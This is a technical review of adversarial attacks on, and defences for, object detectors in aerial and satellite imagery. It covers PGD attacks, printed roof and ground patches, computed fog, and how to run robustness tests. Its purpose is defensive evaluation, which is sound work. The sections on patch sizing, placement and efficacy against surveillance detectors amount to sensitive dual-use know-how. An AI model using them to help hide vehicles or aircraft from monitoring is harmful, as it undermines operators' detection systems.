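# Adversarially robust object detection in aerial, drone and satellite imagery

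## How aerial object detectors work and how altered images defeat them

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image and drawing a box around each one. Aerial object detection does this with images that satellites, aircraft or drones take from above, and the objects are mostly vehicles, ships, aircraft and fixed structures such as storage tanks and bridges. Most detectors are deep neural networks, which work well on ordinary images. But someone who knows how such a network computes its output can change an image by amounts too small to notice and make boxes vanish, move or carry the wrong label. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a detector keeps working despite such deliberate changes.

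Armed forces have the clearest reason to want detectors that resist altered images. They collect far more overhead pictures than analysts can look through, so they use detectors to select which ones analysts see. If a detector misses a bomber on an airfield, probably nobody looks at the picture, which gives the bomber's owner a reason to fool the detector. Civilian users face fewer adversaries but also rely on detectors' counts. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, list environmental monitoring, transport, urban planning and disaster management among the uses. Missing a vehicle in a flood zone is equally serious whether or not someone caused the error deliberately.

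### From pixels to boxes

An image enters the detector as a grid of brightness values from 0 to 255. A list comes out. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, write it as

$$f(x) \rightarrow \{p_k, b_k\}_{k=1}^{K}$$

where K, the number of detections, varies from image to image. Each $p_k$ is a set of probabilities over the possible classes, with "background" as one of them, and each $b_k$ holds four numbers for the position, width and height of a box. The probability of the winning class serves as the detection's confidence. An oriented box, which follows a ship or truck lying at an angle, needs a fifth number for the rotation.

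All common detectors begin with a backbone, which turns pixels into features on coarser grids. One grid cell may cover 8, 16 or 32 pixels of the image in each direction. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN then proposes regions that might contain an object, classifies each region and refines its box. One-stage detectors, the best known being the YOLO family, skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes everywhere on the grid at once. They are faster but, according to *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025), may be slightly less accurate.

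Both approaches tend to put several boxes on the same aircraft. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which runs after the network has finished. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the version for oriented boxes in *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images*. The software first deletes every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. Then, wherever two of the remaining boxes overlap by more than a second threshold, it keeps the more confident one and deletes the other. These settings affect accuracy even without an attack. For one small detector, raising the confidence threshold from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 75.6%.

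Transformer detectors avoid the clean-up. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced the first, DETR, in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. It has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, and each slot outputs either one object or the answer "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every true object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairs that give the lowest total mismatch in class and box, and the loss pushes all other slots towards "no object". The slots also exchange information, so the network itself learns to avoid duplicates. DETR was weak on small objects, which would be a serious handicap in overhead imagery, but its descendants have caught up. Ding, Zhou and colleagues tested real-time versions that predict oriented boxes, and these score between 77.7% and 80.2% on DOTA-v1.0, the standard aerial benchmark. YOLO detectors have also moved towards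 avoiding the clean-up. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train one output branch with many boxes per object and a second with a single box per object, and use the second when the detector runs.

How an attacker hides an aircraft depends on the detector's design. In a detector that uses NMS, the attacker only has to lower the aircraft's confidence below the threshold, which removes its box before NMS compares it with other boxes. In a transformer detector, the attacker raises the probability of "no object" instead.

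### Scoring the boxes

Measuring how much an attack harms a detector requires a score. The first part of that score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual rule that a prediction counts as correct if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5. For example, if a true box is 20 by 20 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 5 pixels too far to the right, they share 15 × 20 = 300 square pixels and together cover 500. The IoU is 0.6, so the prediction counts as correct. If the predicted box is also 5 pixels too low, the IoU falls to 0.39 and the prediction counts as a false alarm.

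Average precision (AP) then combines false alarms and missed objects. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Suppose an airfield holds four aircraft and the detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
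| 0.70 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each correct box adds a quarter to recall, so the area here is ¼ × (1 + 1 + ¾), or about 69%. The aircraft that the detector missed adds nothing. If an attacker erases the two highest-confidence boxes, one correct box remains, ranked below a false alarm, and AP drops to 12.5%. The attacker could also have lowered AP by adding high-confidence boxes where there are no aircraft and leaving the real detections alone, so a defender cannot tell from a fall in AP alone which kind of failure occurred.

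mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. AP50 is the score when a detection needs an IoU of only 0.5 to count as correct. COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, uses a stricter main score, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 (*Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection*, 2018). COCO also scores objects separately by size: AP_S covers those under 32 × 32 pixels in area, AP_L those over 96 × 96, and AP_M those in between.

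### What changes when the camera looks down

The obvious difference in aerial images is that objects tend to be small. Ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers, determines how many pixels an object gets. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset whose images range from 0.1 metres per pixel for a camera on an aircraft to about 0.8 for two Chinese satellites, and up to 4.5 for some Google Earth pictures. A car 4.5 metres long is therefore 45 pixels long at 0.1 metres per pixel, fewer than 6 at 0.8 and only 1 at 4.5. In this dataset, 77% of objects are between 10 and 50 pixels high, compared with 43% in COCO. An error of a few pixels lowers the IoU of a small box much more than that of a large one, so small objects have less margin for error even before an image is altered.

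Objects seen from above also point in any direction and crowd together, so ordinary upright boxes work poorly. For example, if two trucks, each 40 by 10 pixels, are parked side by side at 45 degrees with a gap of 2 pixels, their oriented boxes do not overlap. But the upright box around each truck is a square about 35 pixels wide, mostly filled with tarmac and the neighbouring truck, and the two squares have an IoU of about 0.41. Ding, Xue and colleagues set the overlap threshold for upright boxes at 0.3, so NMS would delete one truck's box even without an attack.

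A typical image from one of the satellites measures 29,200 by 27,620 pixels, too large for an ordinary graphics card to process at once. The standard practice is to cut it into roughly 1,200 tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with neighbouring tiles overlapping by 200 pixels. The detector runs on each tile, the software maps the boxes back to the full scene, and another round of NMS removes duplicates from the overlaps. Most tiles contain almost nothing to detect, since objects fill only 0.3% of the pixels in the satellite images.

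Labels are also scarce because someone has to draw a box around each object. Developers commonly start with a network already trained on ground-level photographs, then continue training it on whatever aerial data they have.

Six datasets recur in the research on robustness, and their sizes go some way to explaining how much weight a result can bear.

- **DOTA** comes in three versions. Xia, Bai and colleagues (2017), in *DOTA*, released the first with 2,806 images and 188,282 objects in 15 classes, all with oriented boxes. Version 1.5 labels objects under 10 pixels in the same images, which brings the count to 402,089, and version 2.0 has 11,268 images and 1,793,658 objects. A score "on DOTA" means little until one knows which version.
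- **DIOR** has 23,463 Google Earth images with 190,288 objects in 20 classes. Its boxes are upright.
- **HRSC2016** contains only ships: 2,976 of them in 1,061 images, with oriented boxes.
- **UCAS-AOD** covers vehicles and aircraft, with 14,596 objects in 1,510 images.
- **VisDrone** offers 10,209 drone images for detection, with upright boxes in 10 classes.
- **COWC** marks 32,716 vehicles in 53 large aerial images, each with a single point at its centre, so anyone who wants boxes has to make them.

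Even the largest of these datasets, DOTA-v2.0, has few examples of some classes. More than two thirds of its objects are small vehicles, while 893 are helicopters.

### Adversarial examples and how to compute one

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make an image classifier fail by adding a barely perceptible pattern, which they computed by maximising the network's error. The same pattern often caused errors in a second network trained on different images. An adversarial example is an input that looks natural and lies very close to a real input, but makes the model give a wrong output. The problem persists after more than a decade of work, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that it affects most convolutional networks, the type on which many detectors are built.

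The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. A common choice is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. Random noise of that size would mostly be harmless, but an attacker chooses each change for its effect on the network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that such changes are dangerous because networks behave in a largely linear way, so many tiny changes that shift the output in the same direction add up. A colour tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has over three million values that an attacker can change.

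Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to choose the changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. With the step counter written out, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after t steps, y the correct answer and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss would change if each pixel value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and the attack moves each value that way by a small step α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ back to its edge. With ε = 8 and α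 = 2, a pixel value of 120 can rise to 122, 124, 126 and 128, but the projection keeps it from rising further. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, with a step of size ε.

The same formula can be used to attack a detector by replacing L with the detector's loss. That loss has one part for classes and one for boxes. Zhang and Wang found that raising either part damages both the predicted classes and the predicted boxes, partly because both depend on the same backbone. In their illustration, a standard detector fails completely on a street-level photograph altered with a budget of 8, although the photograph looks unchanged.

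### Training against the attack

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues state it for a classifier as a single problem. For a training set of N images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change $\delta_i$ to image $x_i$, with label $y_i$, that most increases the current network's loss without moving any pixel value by more than ε. In the outer minimization, the defender looks for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over all N images. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to get the attacked images right. The next batch needs a new attack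 because the old perturbations were made for the weights before the update.

If the maximum loss within the budget is small for an image, no change within that budget can fool the network on it. But PGD only searches for this maximum and might miss it. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that other attacks using gradients would do no better. They could not rule out rare points with higher loss. Under the strongest attack they tried, their best networks of 2017 kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The researchers needed much larger networks than classifying unaltered images requires.

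With ten PGD steps, the method takes about eleven times the computation of normal training, because each step adds a forward and backward pass through the network for every batch. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the protection holds mainly against the type of attack used in training. A network trained to withstand faint noise over the whole image may therefore still fail when someone paints a bold pattern on a roof.

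The formula is also harder to apply to detectors than to classifiers, because it assumes one label and one loss per image. A detector has a class loss and a box loss, summed over sometimes hundreds of objects in a tile, and the change that most increases one loss is often not the one that most increases the other.

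## Deciding which attacker to defend against

No detector withstands every possible change to an image, so developers have to decide what to defend against before training or testing one. A threat model records that decision by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, an attacker might want parked cars to go undetected by a drone at 60 metres, have a copy of the detector, and be able to lay one printed sheet on each car's roof. A detector that passes a test under this threat model may still fail against someone who edits the drone's video, because that person can change every pixel.

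### What the attacker can change, knows and wants

Which attacker to defend against depends mostly on whether the attacker can alter the image file or only the scene. Mei and colleagues distinguish digital attacks, which change pixel values after the camera has recorded them, from physical attacks, which change the object itself or the conditions under which the camera records it. A digital attacker can set each pixel exactly, but a physical attacker's pattern has to survive printing, sunlight, air and the camera lens before it reaches the detector. Faint changes spread over a whole scene are lost because the camera cannot pick them up. Physical attackers therefore use adversarial patches, which cover a small area but can have any colour that a printer can produce.

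Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker computes the changes with full access to the detector, while a transfer attacker computes them on another detector and hopes they also fool the target. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) assumes white-box access because a detector may come from open-source code, an attacker might reverse-engineer a closed one, and a defender should know the worst case. But *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone hiding an aircraft cannot know beforehand which detector will process the drone footage. Testing with white-box attacks is still safer, because the result of a transfer attack depends on which substitute detector the tester picked, and a poor pick makes the defended detector look more robust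 than it is.

An attacker may want the detector to miss objects, report objects that do not exist, or mislabel real ones. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, note that cheap, low-tech ways of hiding and faking objects already exist. They consider a patch interesting only if it beats these methods, for example by working better than a printed picture of some other object. Mislabelling could matter at sea, and Adhikari and colleagues cite earlier patches that made a classifier label a military vessel as civilian. Most experiments on overhead detectors, however, aim at missed objects, so there is much less evidence about attacks that fake objects, such as decoys on an airfield.

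### Who could carry out each kind of change

Access largely determines who is a plausible attacker, and it differs between a satellite, a crewed aircraft and a drone.

| Change | Against a satellite | Against a crewed aircraft | Against a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint changes to the whole image | An intruder in the onboard storage, the downlink or the ground archive | An intruder in the recorder, the data link or the archive | An intruder in the drone's computer or its video link |
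| Patch on the object | The owner of something large, such as an airliner or a ship | The owner of a vehicle or anything larger | Anyone who can reach the object with a printed sheet |
| Patch beside the object | Whoever controls the ground around it and can cover many metres | Whoever controls the ground around it | Anyone who can lay printed strips on the ground |
| Fog or cloud pattern | An intruder who can edit the image file | An intruder who can edit the image file | An intruder who can edit the image file |

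An attacker who uses fog patterns needs access to the image file, because nobody can arrange real fog in a computed shape. An attacker can produce real smoke, but smoke hides an object from people as well as software, and training can't help a detector find an object that the camera didn't record.

### How many pixels a patch gets

The entries for patches vary because the number of pixels a patch fills depends on ground sample distance, the width of ground each pixel covers. In the xView satellite images that Hartnett and colleagues used, each pixel is 0.3 metres wide, so a patch 1 metre square is about 3 pixels across and fills about 11 pixels. A low-flying drone can achieve pixels 2 centimetres wide, and the same patch is then 50 pixels across and fills 2,500. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attacker controls about 33 values in the satellite image and 7,500 in the drone image.

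Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express the loss of detail as

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

where R is the number of pattern elements along one side of the patch, s the length of that side in metres, and g the ground sample distance in metres per pixel. The result, ρ, is how many elements fall within the width of one image pixel. If the 1-metre patch has 256 elements per side, ρ is about 77 for the satellite and 5 for the drone. The sensor averages detail this fine into a single colour. An attacker who knows the ground sample distance can allow for that by designing a coarser pattern. Shrestha and colleagues do so by blurring the pattern while they compute it, for a 2-metre patch and pixels of 5.6 centimetres.

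The object and the patch shrink together, so the patch covers the same share of the object at any distance. A car 4.5 metres long is only 15 pixels long in the satellite image, and a 3-by-3-pixel block of odd colours on its roof might be enough to confuse some detectors. But with so few pixels, the attacker has far fewer patterns to choose from. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018) provides some evidence that this makes attacks weaker. In its experiments on scene classifiers, attacks often failed on classes that tend to fill large scenes, such as stadiums and shopping malls. The paper hypothesises that this is because a change of fixed physical size covers fewer pixels in those scenes.

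The patch would have to be 15 metres wide to span 50 pixels again at 0.3 metres per pixel. That is too wide for a car, but it would fit on a ship's deck or a warehouse roof.

### What happens when the patch leaves the computer

Adhikari and colleagues found that small patches digitally added to images can hide whole aircraft from YOLOv2. They computed the patches on 2,200 tiles from DOTA and tested them on 850. YOLOv2 gives each box an objectness score, which is its confidence that the box contains any object. The researchers adjusted the patch pattern to lower the highest objectness score in each image, and penalised colours that printers cannot reproduce. They treated YOLOv2's detections on the unaltered tiles as the ground truth, so its AP before the attack was 100%.

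A patch one tenth as wide and high as the aircraft's box, covering 1% of its area, cut AP to 37.8%. Random noise of the same size left AP at 94.0%, so most of the drop came from the patch's pattern rather than from covering part of the aircraft. A patch twice as wide cut AP to 5.6%, but noise of that size also cut it to 52.3%. When placed next to the aircraft, the larger patch lowered AP only to 83.3%. Duller colours made the small patch much weaker, which is a problem for an attacker who doesn't want people to notice it.

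On an airliner 40 metres long, the small patch would be about 4 metres wide and span 13 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel. Large aircraft are therefore a more plausible target than cars for attacks on satellite imagery. However, Adhikari and colleagues never put a printed patch on a real aircraft, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) used scale models for its physical checks.

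Du and colleagues tested their patches outdoors. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on COWC to a modest AP50 of 50% and attacked it at two sites: a side street that they photographed from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park that they filmed from a drone at 60 metres. They computed patches on 780 images of the street and 500 of the car park. One design was a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet for the car roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 by 0.2 metres, so that a driver could park between them without altering the car. The researchers printed the patches on coated paper and filmed three cars with and without them, about 7,350 frames in all.

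In the street, roof patches reduced two cars' objectness scores to between 20% and 34% of their usual values, depending on light and movement. Ground strips reduced the same cars' scores to 43% and 75%. In the car park, roof patches reduced three cars' scores to 21%, 51% and 75%. If those three cars normally scored 0.9, they would now score about 0.19, 0.46 and 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss the first two and still report the third.

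These results are evidence of a threat to low-flying drones, but they probably overstate the effect of the computed pattern. In the edited images of the car park, a random pattern on the roof reduced objectness by an average of 51%. Outdoors, Du and colleagues compared the printed patches only with bare cars, so the effect of a random printed sheet is unknown. For two of the three cars in the car park, the printed patch reduced objectness by no more than the random pattern had in the edited images. The test also favoured the attacker, who had the detector's weights and hundreds of pictures of the site.

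A more recent study appears at first to confirm the outdoor results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report the same two places, the same numbers of frames and the same physical scores as Du and colleagues, whom they credit for the table of results. It should not count as a second outdoor experiment. What Woo and Lee add is a new set of tests on edited images of the street, where the detector's mAP without patches was 56.2%:

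| Where the patch lies | mAP, random pattern | mAP, computed pattern | Reduction in objectness, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 72.6% |
| Around the car on three sides | 27.3% | 7.5% | 85.5% |
| On both sides of the car | 39.7% | 10.9% | 67.4% |

Woo and Lee conclude that patches around the car work best in edited images and patches on the roof work best outdoors. This is true when attacks are ranked by objectness, but by mAP the roof patch was already the strongest in the edited images, so the ranking does not reverse. Their conclusion that simulating weather while computing a patch does not help the attacker also depends on the metric. Patches computed with simulated weather reduced objectness less but lowered mAP more in all three positions. A defender should therefore ask for mAP, or better still a count of missed objects, before accepting a ranking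 of attacks.

Attacks did poorly in other outdoor tests. Hartnett and colleagues used a drone to record 22 videos of a Jeep in the Californian desert, with and without printed patches, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN and describe the physical attacks as "entirely ineffective". They also caution that some evaluations were qualitative and that they did not explore the possible settings systematically.

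The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hartnett and colleagues computed their patches on existing datasets and tested them in a place that looked quite different, with glare on the car and dust behind it. Du and colleagues tailored theirs to the test location and filmed from at most half the height. Patches can probably work at close range against an attacker's own copy of the detector in a familiar place, but the effect seems fragile if any of these conditions changes. Neither experiment used a satellite, although Du and colleagues present their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery.

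Shrestha and colleagues added the controls that the earlier outdoor work lacked. They simulated roof decals using only colours measured from a real printer, and compared every result with a control decal of the same size. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from putting any object on the roof. The computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points on any of four detectors. It did better against some segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of drawing boxes, adding 12 points in one case. When they printed decals and photographed them, they detected no effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. The upper limit on the effect was 13.3%, above the 12.1% they had found in simulation.

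Poor colour reproduction also offers little protection. Restricting the pattern to printable colours weakened it against two of the four detectors but strengthened it against three of six segmentation models.

### Fog that an attacker computes

Operators of overhead cameras expect weather to disturb their images, so it makes a good disguise for an attack. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents FogFool, an attack that adds computed fog to an image. FogFool starts from Perlin noise, which graphics artists use to draw smoke and clouds. It then repeatedly adjusts the fog's density to increase the network's error, smoothing the result after each step so that it still looks natural.

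Zhuang and colleagues tested FogFool on scene classifiers, which give a whole image one label such as "harbour" or "golf course", but not on object detectors. On one dataset, it changed the classifiers' answers for 96.8% of the images they had previously got right, and on another for almost 100%. With random fog of the same density, most classifiers kept over 90% of their usual accuracy. A developer who tests a detector only with random fog would therefore learn little about how it handles fog computed to cause errors.

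FogFool also carried over to classifiers that the attacker had not used. Fog computed on three networks and tested on five others succeeded for 51.6% of images on the smaller dataset and 83.7% on the larger, compared with 50.6% and 76.3% for the best competing method. This is partly because fog consists of broad, smooth changes, which different networks seem to respond to in similar ways. The same property helps it survive image cleaning. After one type of smoothing, FogFool still fooled one network on 68.3% of images, while PGD fooled it on only 23.8%.

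These comparisons favour FogFool somewhat, because it has no perturbation budget. At the setting that Zhuang and colleagues chose, fog makes up 60% of each pixel's value and the original image 40%. The fog is visible, so an operator could check the image against weather records or another picture from the same hour. The word "physically" in the title refers to how the fog looks, and an attacker would still have to edit the image file. Earlier researchers attacked aerial detectors with simulated weather, and others have studied simulated-cloud attacks and defences for a related task. Detectors may therefore well be vulnerable to FogFool too, but how vulnerable is unknown.

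### Whether to test changes to the whole image

Most robustness research uses faint changes to the whole image, and one objection is that real attackers would not bother with these. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an intruder in a defender's network could do far more damage by deleting the images, or by pasting tarmac over the aircraft, which would also fool human analysts.

They allow one exception. If one organisation collects the images and another analyses them, an attacker could alter the pictures on the way between the two. Satellite imagery often passes between organisations in this way. *Securing Satellite Link Segment* (2024) lists onboard image storage and the delivery of images to the ground station among an attacker's possible targets. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) adds that someone in the middle of a link could feed adversarial data to machine learning systems,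 and that limited bandwidth makes the corruption hard to notice. It classes such attacks as prospective threats, inferred from existing systems and from attacks on the ground. Faint changes would also be harder to detect than cruder sabotage, because the picture would look intact to anyone who checked it.

The main defence against a compromised link between satellite and analyst is to secure the link. If the satellite signs each image cryptographically, the analyst can detect any later change, however faint, and the detector loses no accuracy on unaltered images. Signing fails only if the intruder alters the image before the satellite signs it or tampers with the analyst's computer after the check. Adversarial training against whole-image changes is worth the lost accuracy mostly where the operator cannot secure the chain, for example when a supplier provides unsigned images.

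A white-box PGD test needs no printer, aircraft or flight permit, and anyone can repeat it under identical conditions. It also approximates the worst case for a given perturbation budget. If a hardened detector's accuracy collapses at a budget of 2, the hardening has not worked against this kind of attacker. But a good score is only weak evidence of robustness to patches, which can change a few pixels across the entire brightness range, so a developer who worries about both attackers needs to test against both.

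### Satellites and drones need different tests

For a satellite with 0.3-metre pixels, printed sheets on cars are a poor use of testing effort. Tests should start with large patterns on aircraft, ships and roofs, and patterns on the ground beside them. They should simulate the sensor's blur, because a patch pasted in at full sharpness contains detail that the satellite would not record. They should also cover whole-image attacks and digitally added fog if the images pass through systems that the operator does not control.

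For a drone, the order is reversed. Patches on and beside vehicles come first because anyone with a large printer can make them, and because the outdoor evidence, though thin, comes from heights at which drones fly. The test should cover several heights, since a patch spans fewer pixels as the drone climbs. If a camera has 2-centimetre pixels at 60 metres, a 1-metre patch is 50 pixels across at that height and 25 at 120 metres. Each computed patch should also be compared with a random one of the same size. Otherwise the developer may train against a particular pattern when the detector's weakness is anything unfamiliar on a roof. Whole-image attacks matter about as much as they do for a satellite if the drone sends its video to the ground for analysis. They matter less if the detector runs on the drone, because an attacker who intercepts the video link then cannot change what the detector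 receives.

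## Setting up a test of robustness that can be trusted

To measure robustness, a tester searches for changes to the input that break the detector and reports the accuracy that remains. A poor search finds few such changes and makes the detector look strong, so a published figure is only an upper limit that a better attack might lower. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many evaluations use mismatched models, unverified attack code, or unequal amounts of computation for competing attacks. A tester can avoid most of these mistakes by working in a fixed order and setting the rules before seeing any results.

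### Before the first attack

Testers have to define the threat model first, including whether the attacker knows about the defence. If they leave this until later, they will be tempted to choose an attack that the detector happens to withstand.

Splitting aerial images into training and test sets takes more care than splitting ordinary photographs, because neighbouring tiles overlap. If the tiles are shuffled first, the same aircraft can end up in both sets, so it is safer to assign whole scenes to one or the other. Video frames taken close together can also be near-duplicates. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 843 images from one camera above a side street, with the first 780 for training and the last 63 for testing. Keeping the images in order separates most near-duplicates, but the test still covers only one street. The split should also apply to the attacker. In *ARMOR*, the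 attacker could compute patches only on training images, since a real attacker cannot tune a printed patch to pictures that nobody has taken yet.

The tester then trains an ordinary detector on the same data, at the same image size, and measures its clean accuracy. Comparing this baseline with the defended detector shows how much clean accuracy the defence sacrifices, and attacking the baseline shows whether the attack works. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) reports that an attack with a budget of 8 on everyday photographs reduced the AP50 of an undefended SSD, an early one-stage detector, from 76.2% to 1.3%. If an undefended detector keeps most of its accuracy under an attack of this kind, the attack code is probably faulty.

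*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) provides ready-made code that runs the PGD and FGSM attacks against most common detector designs. It comes with three datasets of ground-level photographs, so anyone testing an aerial detector has to add their own aerial images.

The tester should alter a large scene as a whole before cutting it into tiles. Attacking overlapping tiles separately would give the area they share two different sets of pixel values, which no attacker could produce in a single image file.

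### Attacking classes, boxes and both

It is hard to know in advance whether an attacker should raise a detector's class loss or its box loss, so Li and colleagues ran PGD three times on each detector: on the class loss, on the box loss, and on both together, weighted to account for class imbalance. An adversarially trained Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 58.5% on clean images. Its AP50 fell to 19.0% under the class attack, 40.3% under the box attack and 21.8% under the combined attack. Testing with only the box attack would have made the detector look about twice as robust as it was under the class attack.

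The combined attack, on both classes and boxes, can also be the strongest. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on undefended detectors in aerial images. Attacking only the classes cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 88.3% to 55.2%, while the combined attack cut it to 47.8%. Two other detectors also lost more mAP under the combined attack.

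The choice of box loss also matters. An older loss is designed to stretch every box over the whole image, which is impossible when the attacker may alter only a few small areas. Its gradient therefore stays large throughout the attack and can outweigh the class loss. Sun and colleagues replaced it with a loss that pushes each box away from its original position until the two no longer overlap. With the older loss, Faster R-CNN would have kept 50.9%. A tester should run all three attacks and report the lowest result.

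### How a smaller step exposed RobustDet

RobustDet is a version of SSD with a discriminator meant to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. Its developers claimed an AP50 of 41.5% under a class-loss attack with a budget of 8. Li and colleagues, who call RobustDet AARD, reran the attack on the released code and weights, changing only the PGD step size from 8 to 2. AP50 fell to 0.7%, lower than the undefended SSD's.

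When the step is as large as the budget, PGD can try only a few values for each pixel. Suppose the budget is 8 and the attack starts from the clean image, where one pixel has the value 120. A step of 8 moves it to 112 or 128, and after that it can only be 112, 120 or 128. With steps of 2, it can reach any of nine values. The attack also recalculates the gradient after each small step, whereas a step of 8 follows a direction that may already be wrong halfway through.

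Large steps also happened to suit this defence. Li and colleagues found that the discriminator worked only on large changes and that several small updates easily evaded it. Presumably the first step of 8 was already enough for the discriminator to classify the image as attacked. With small steps, the attack could start building its perturbation while the discriminator still classified the image as clean.

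RobustDet's accuracy on clean images should have raised suspicion, because at 75.4% it was almost as high as the undefended SSD's. Three other SSD detectors that Li and colleagues trained adversarially scored only about 55% on clean images, but still scored around 20% under the class attack. When a defence barely lowers clean accuracy, it is more likely that nobody has attacked it properly than that it is a breakthrough.

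Li and colleagues ran 20-step attacks with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, and ε/4 did the most damage, so smaller steps are not always better. The best step size may differ on another detector, so the tester should try several and then keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.

PGD can get stuck, so the tester runs it from several random points within the budget and keeps the worst result for each image. AP is computed over a whole set of images, so the tester has to use another measure to pick the worst result for a single image, such as the highest loss or the most missed objects.

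Trying three losses, four step sizes and five random starts, at 20 steps per run, takes 1,200 passes through the network for each image. At ten passes a second, a graphics card would need about 67 hours for 2,000 images. It is faster to find the strongest settings on a hundred or so images and use only those for the full test.

A last check is to raise the budget. With a budget of 255 the attacker can turn every image plain grey, so accuracy has to reach zero. If accuracy levels off well above zero as the budget grows, the attack is failing for some technical reason, and the results at small budgets can't be trusted either.

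### Attacking the defence itself

An attack computed for an ordinary detector may fail against a defended one only because the two detectors differ. An adaptive attack rules out this explanation because the attacker knows the defence and optimizes against it. If the defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as image compression, the attacker replaces that step with an approximation that has one.

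Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on cars with patches on their roofs. They measured mean confidence, the detector's average objectness score over all the real cars. A YOLOv3 fine-tuned on images of the street gave cars a mean confidence of 0.36 when the patch was made using the original detector, and 0.14 when it was made using the fine-tuned detector itself. Their defence, ARMOR, scored 0.73 and 0.62 respectively.

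The study then varied the adaptive attack on ARMOR. A different optimizer weakened the attack, and mean confidence for the cars rose to 0.66. Lowering the average score of all detections instead of the highest score brought mean confidence down to 0.52. Starting from a random pattern instead of the patch computed for the undefended detector reduced it the most, to 0.48. ARMOR still did better than the other defences in the study, but mean confidence was now just below a detection threshold of 0.5 instead of above it. Combining the changes might lower it further.

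In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors. They found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences, although ARMOR held up better than most. Complex or randomised defences resisted relatively well, but this may be partly because it is hard to optimise an attack against them. A randomised defence, for example, gives a slightly different gradient each time it runs, so a tester should average the gradient over several runs before concluding that such a defence is robust.

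### When the metrics disagree

The usual measures of an attack's damage can rank detectors in opposite orders. Suppose detector A finds 90 of 100 ships and an attack hides 30 of them, while detector B finds 50 and the attack hides 10. The attack success rate, the share of detected objects that the attack removes, is 33% for A and 20% for B, so B looks more robust, even though A still finds 60 ships under attack and B finds 40.

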